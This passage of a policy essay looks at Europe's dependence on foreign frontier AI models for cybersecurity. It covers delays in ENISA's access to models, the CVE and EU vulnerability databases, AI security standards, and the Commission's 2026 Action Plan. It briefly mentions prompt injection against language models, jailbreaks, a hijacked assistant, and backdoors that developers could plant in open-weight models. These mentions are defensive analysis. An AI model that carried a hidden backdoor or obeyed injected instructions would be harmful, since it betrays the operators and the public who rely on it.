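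OpenAI gave European authorities access to its models much sooner. It offered the Commission a new model in the spring, while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also received GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The same European law applied to both companies, so the difference between OpenAI's week and Anthropic's five months must come mostly from the companies' own policies and from Washington. OpenAI was also seeking European customers at the time. Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica were already using GPT-5.5, according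 to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*.

The delay matters because a head start in this field is short. The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 outscored Mythos on one set of tests within weeks of the April announcement. Since 1 July, anyone has also been able to rent Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. ENISA's access is still useful because Fable's safeguards block much legitimate security work, but it came three months after the first trusted organisations received the model.

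The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand access to a model, but only to assess the model's risks. It does not entitle ENISA or a hospital to use a model to search its own software for flaws, so European bodies still depend on the developer's consent for that. The Next Web's view that ENISA's access is an early example of the Act at work therefore seems doubtful.

### Shared numbers and shared standards

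The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that when a Finnish agency warns about a flaw, a Portuguese hospital can check its servers for the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended it by 11 months, and the numbering continued without a break.

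Nothing failed, but the scare showed how much depends on one budget decision. At the 2025 rate, about 130 new vulnerabilities a day would have needed CVE numbers. The organisations that assign them hold some in reserve and could have carried on for a while. After that, different countries and firms would probably have started using their own names for the same flaws, and defenders would have spent time matching lists while attackers exploited the flaws.

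ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as NIS2 requires. It uses its own identifiers but takes much of its content from the CVE programme, so it could not have replaced the programme that spring. It has since gained a source of its own, the reports of exploited vulnerabilities that manufacturers file under the Cyber Resilience Act. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) says the database publishes these reports once a fix or workaround exists, if the manufacturer agrees. They will cover only a small part of vulnerabilities, because attackers never use most flaws, but they may be the most useful part, since a utility with little time should first fix the flaws attackers are already using.

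Neither database suits AI models particularly well. A record normally names a product and the affected versions. This works for a specific flaw such as EchoLeak, which has a CVE number, but less well for a hosted model that the developer can change overnight, or for the general vulnerability of language models to prompt injection, which no version has fixed.

The EU has also benefited from work on AI security standards done outside it. In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards body with members from around the world, published the technical specification TS 104 223, which grew out of a British government code of practice. ETSI later turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to disposal, such as securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour.

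The water company can use such a standard as a ready-made list of questions for a foreign vendor. The standard does not measure how often attacks succeed, and following it does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Europe depends least on others here, because a published standard remains usable even if one of the governments behind it loses interest.

### What the Action Plan promises

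The European Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July 2026, a week after the US lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos. In the plan, the Commission complains that providers often choose who gets their strongest models without disclosing their criteria. According to The Record, Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, so it has no legal force. The plan lists nine key actions, and the table shows the four that most directly concern foreign models and shared software.

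| Measure | Due | What it should provide | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access blueprint (Commission, ENISA) | End of 2026 | Criteria for who gets access, security conditions, a common procedure, steps to take if access is withdrawn | Developers' consent, because it creates no new obligations for them |
| Testing platform (ENISA, the Commission's Joint Research Centre) | End of 2026 | Simulated networks where operators can try AI on security tasks | Participants, who bring their own model access and tools and pay their own costs |
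| Open-source campaign, first pilot (ENISA and others) | End of 2026 | Sponsors who help maintain software that critical infrastructure uses | Volunteers among sponsors and projects |
| Evaluation capacity (Commission) | 2027 | Independent tests of AI models, including their hacking abilities | Developers who submit their models |

The blueprint's contingency measures are supposed to define what the EU does when a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model. They have to cope with cases like the June order, which took effect late on a Friday night without warning. A committee that meets on Monday would be too late for an operator whose assistant has already stopped, so the blueprint would have to require operators to arrange a substitute in advance, but as guidance it can only recommend this. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states.

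The testing platform depends on the blueprint, because an organisation without access to Mythos can't test Mythos there. A small utility may not be able to use the platform if it has to bring its own tools and experts. The Commission says participants' results will be combined and that ENISA will publish guidance on using AI securely, which would probably help a small utility more than the platform.

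The platform will test whether an AI model is useful to defenders, while the evaluation capacity will test whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer's safeguards work. Developers may be reluctant to use the evaluation capacity because its results will also support the AI Office. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred evaluations by the UK institute, because it has no regulatory power. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to use independent evaluators, which gives them some reason to take part.

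The open-source campaign is the measure that depends least on foreign decisions. Anyone may inspect and repair open-source software, wherever its authors live, and the plan cites a vendor's finding that 98% of the codebases it examined contain open-source code. A sponsor could pay for a maintainer's time or give the project access to an AI model. For packages such as LiteLLM, sponsors would also have to help secure the publishing process, which attackers used in both attacks.

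Five of the nine key actions are due in the last quarter of 2026: the blueprint, the platform, the pilot campaign, a competition to develop AI that helps repair vulnerabilities, and a set of training modules. In August the European Commission's web page, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, still described the measures in the future tense. As of early December, neither the Commission nor ENISA appears to have announced the completion of any of the five, although they have until the end of the month.

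ENISA published its note on frontier AI in July, got access to Mythos 5 in September and opened the reporting platform on 11 September. The plan deserves little credit for the access or the platform, because the talks about Mythos began before the plan and the Cyber Resilience Act had fixed the platform's date in 2024.

An action plan is good evidence of what the Commission wants done, by whom and by when, but not of whether the measures work. The Commission would complete the plan's key action by publishing a blueprint, even if no developer followed it. To judge the blueprint's effect, an outsider would have to measure how long European agencies wait for a model after its first trusted users get it, and compare that wait across several models and developers. Even then, a shorter wait could just mean that a developer wanted European customers, as OpenAI's quick offers suggest.

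### Build, negotiate or fix the basics

The Commission argues for European models on the grounds that users of foreign ones depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Events in June showed that this can happen. The Commission estimates that Europe's own frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which public budgets can cover. The largest sum the plan gives for AI in cybersecurity is €200 million by the end of the current EU budget period, a thousandth of even €200 billion. The two sums serve different purposes, but the comparison shows how far the funding falls short of the aim. The Commission has chosen a consortium, EUROPA, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, and is also seeking private investors.

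European models would not remove the dependence by themselves. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in the debate on the plan that Europe depends less on foreign models than on the infrastructure behind them. A French or German model on rented American servers could still be shut off, and it would be as open to prompt injection as any other. But the people who decide on its repair or withdrawal would answer to European courts and regulators.

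A cheaper way to guard against withdrawal is to download a model with published weights, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and run it on European machines. The plan aims to open the EU's publicly supported computing centres, the AI Factories, to this kind of use. CERT-EU reports that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, and that some already match them in tests of cybersecurity tasks. No foreign government can order a downloaded copy switched off, though the copy still carries any backdoor its developer planted.

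Supporters of negotiation can point out that it has already produced results, and at far lower cost. ENISA is testing models from two American developers, but it waited months for one of the models and received a version that was no longer the newest. The US government got much more from Anthropic in June, including early access to new models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to work alongside its evaluators, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It could offer to lift an export ban in return. The EU can bargain with access to its market and its powers under the AI Act, but each use of those powers may make developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily.

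Negotiation works better for things that everybody needs and nobody can keep for themselves, such as vulnerability identifiers, methods for testing models and the upkeep of open-source packages. The plan calls for cooperation on these through the G7 and an international network of AI testing bodies that the UK institute coordinates. Europe could also reduce its exposure by helping to fund the CVE programme, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

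The strongest evidence supports putting basic security first. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU's staff used publicly available models to build an AI-powered system for testing software, and it consistently found real, exploitable flaws. Europe's problem is therefore more a shortage of people and procedures to fix flaws than a shortage of discovered flaws. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security, and 43% had carried out no security assessment for a year. These firms would run an AI assistant for a small utility or a town hall, and Mythos would add to the flaws they had not yet fixed.

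Faster patching can still prevent attacks even when the average flaw is exploited before its patch comes out. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a new flaw, on average, seven days before the patch, but that average can hide large differences between flaws. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the average is also seven days before the patch, yet patching within a week would have stopped the attacks on nine of the ten. For the tenth, an operator needs measures that work without a patch, such as taking devices off the public internet. CERT-EU recommends both faster patching and measures of this kind.

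Basic security measures such as patching cannot repair a hosted model or bring back a withdrawn one. But a European operator can start on them without anyone's consent, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI or the US government can refuse a request for access, and a European frontier model is years away. The Commission's plan includes all three approaches, so the disagreement is over how much money each gets and which comes first. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned in the same debate that hackers with the latest models will test every firm's systems, which is a reason to start with whatever can be done this year.

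The water company can prepare for a withdrawn model and a hijacked one with the same measures. It can keep the mailbox and repair orders usable without the assistant, make sure enough clerks know how to sort the letters themselves, and switch the assistant off for a day each year to check whether they can.
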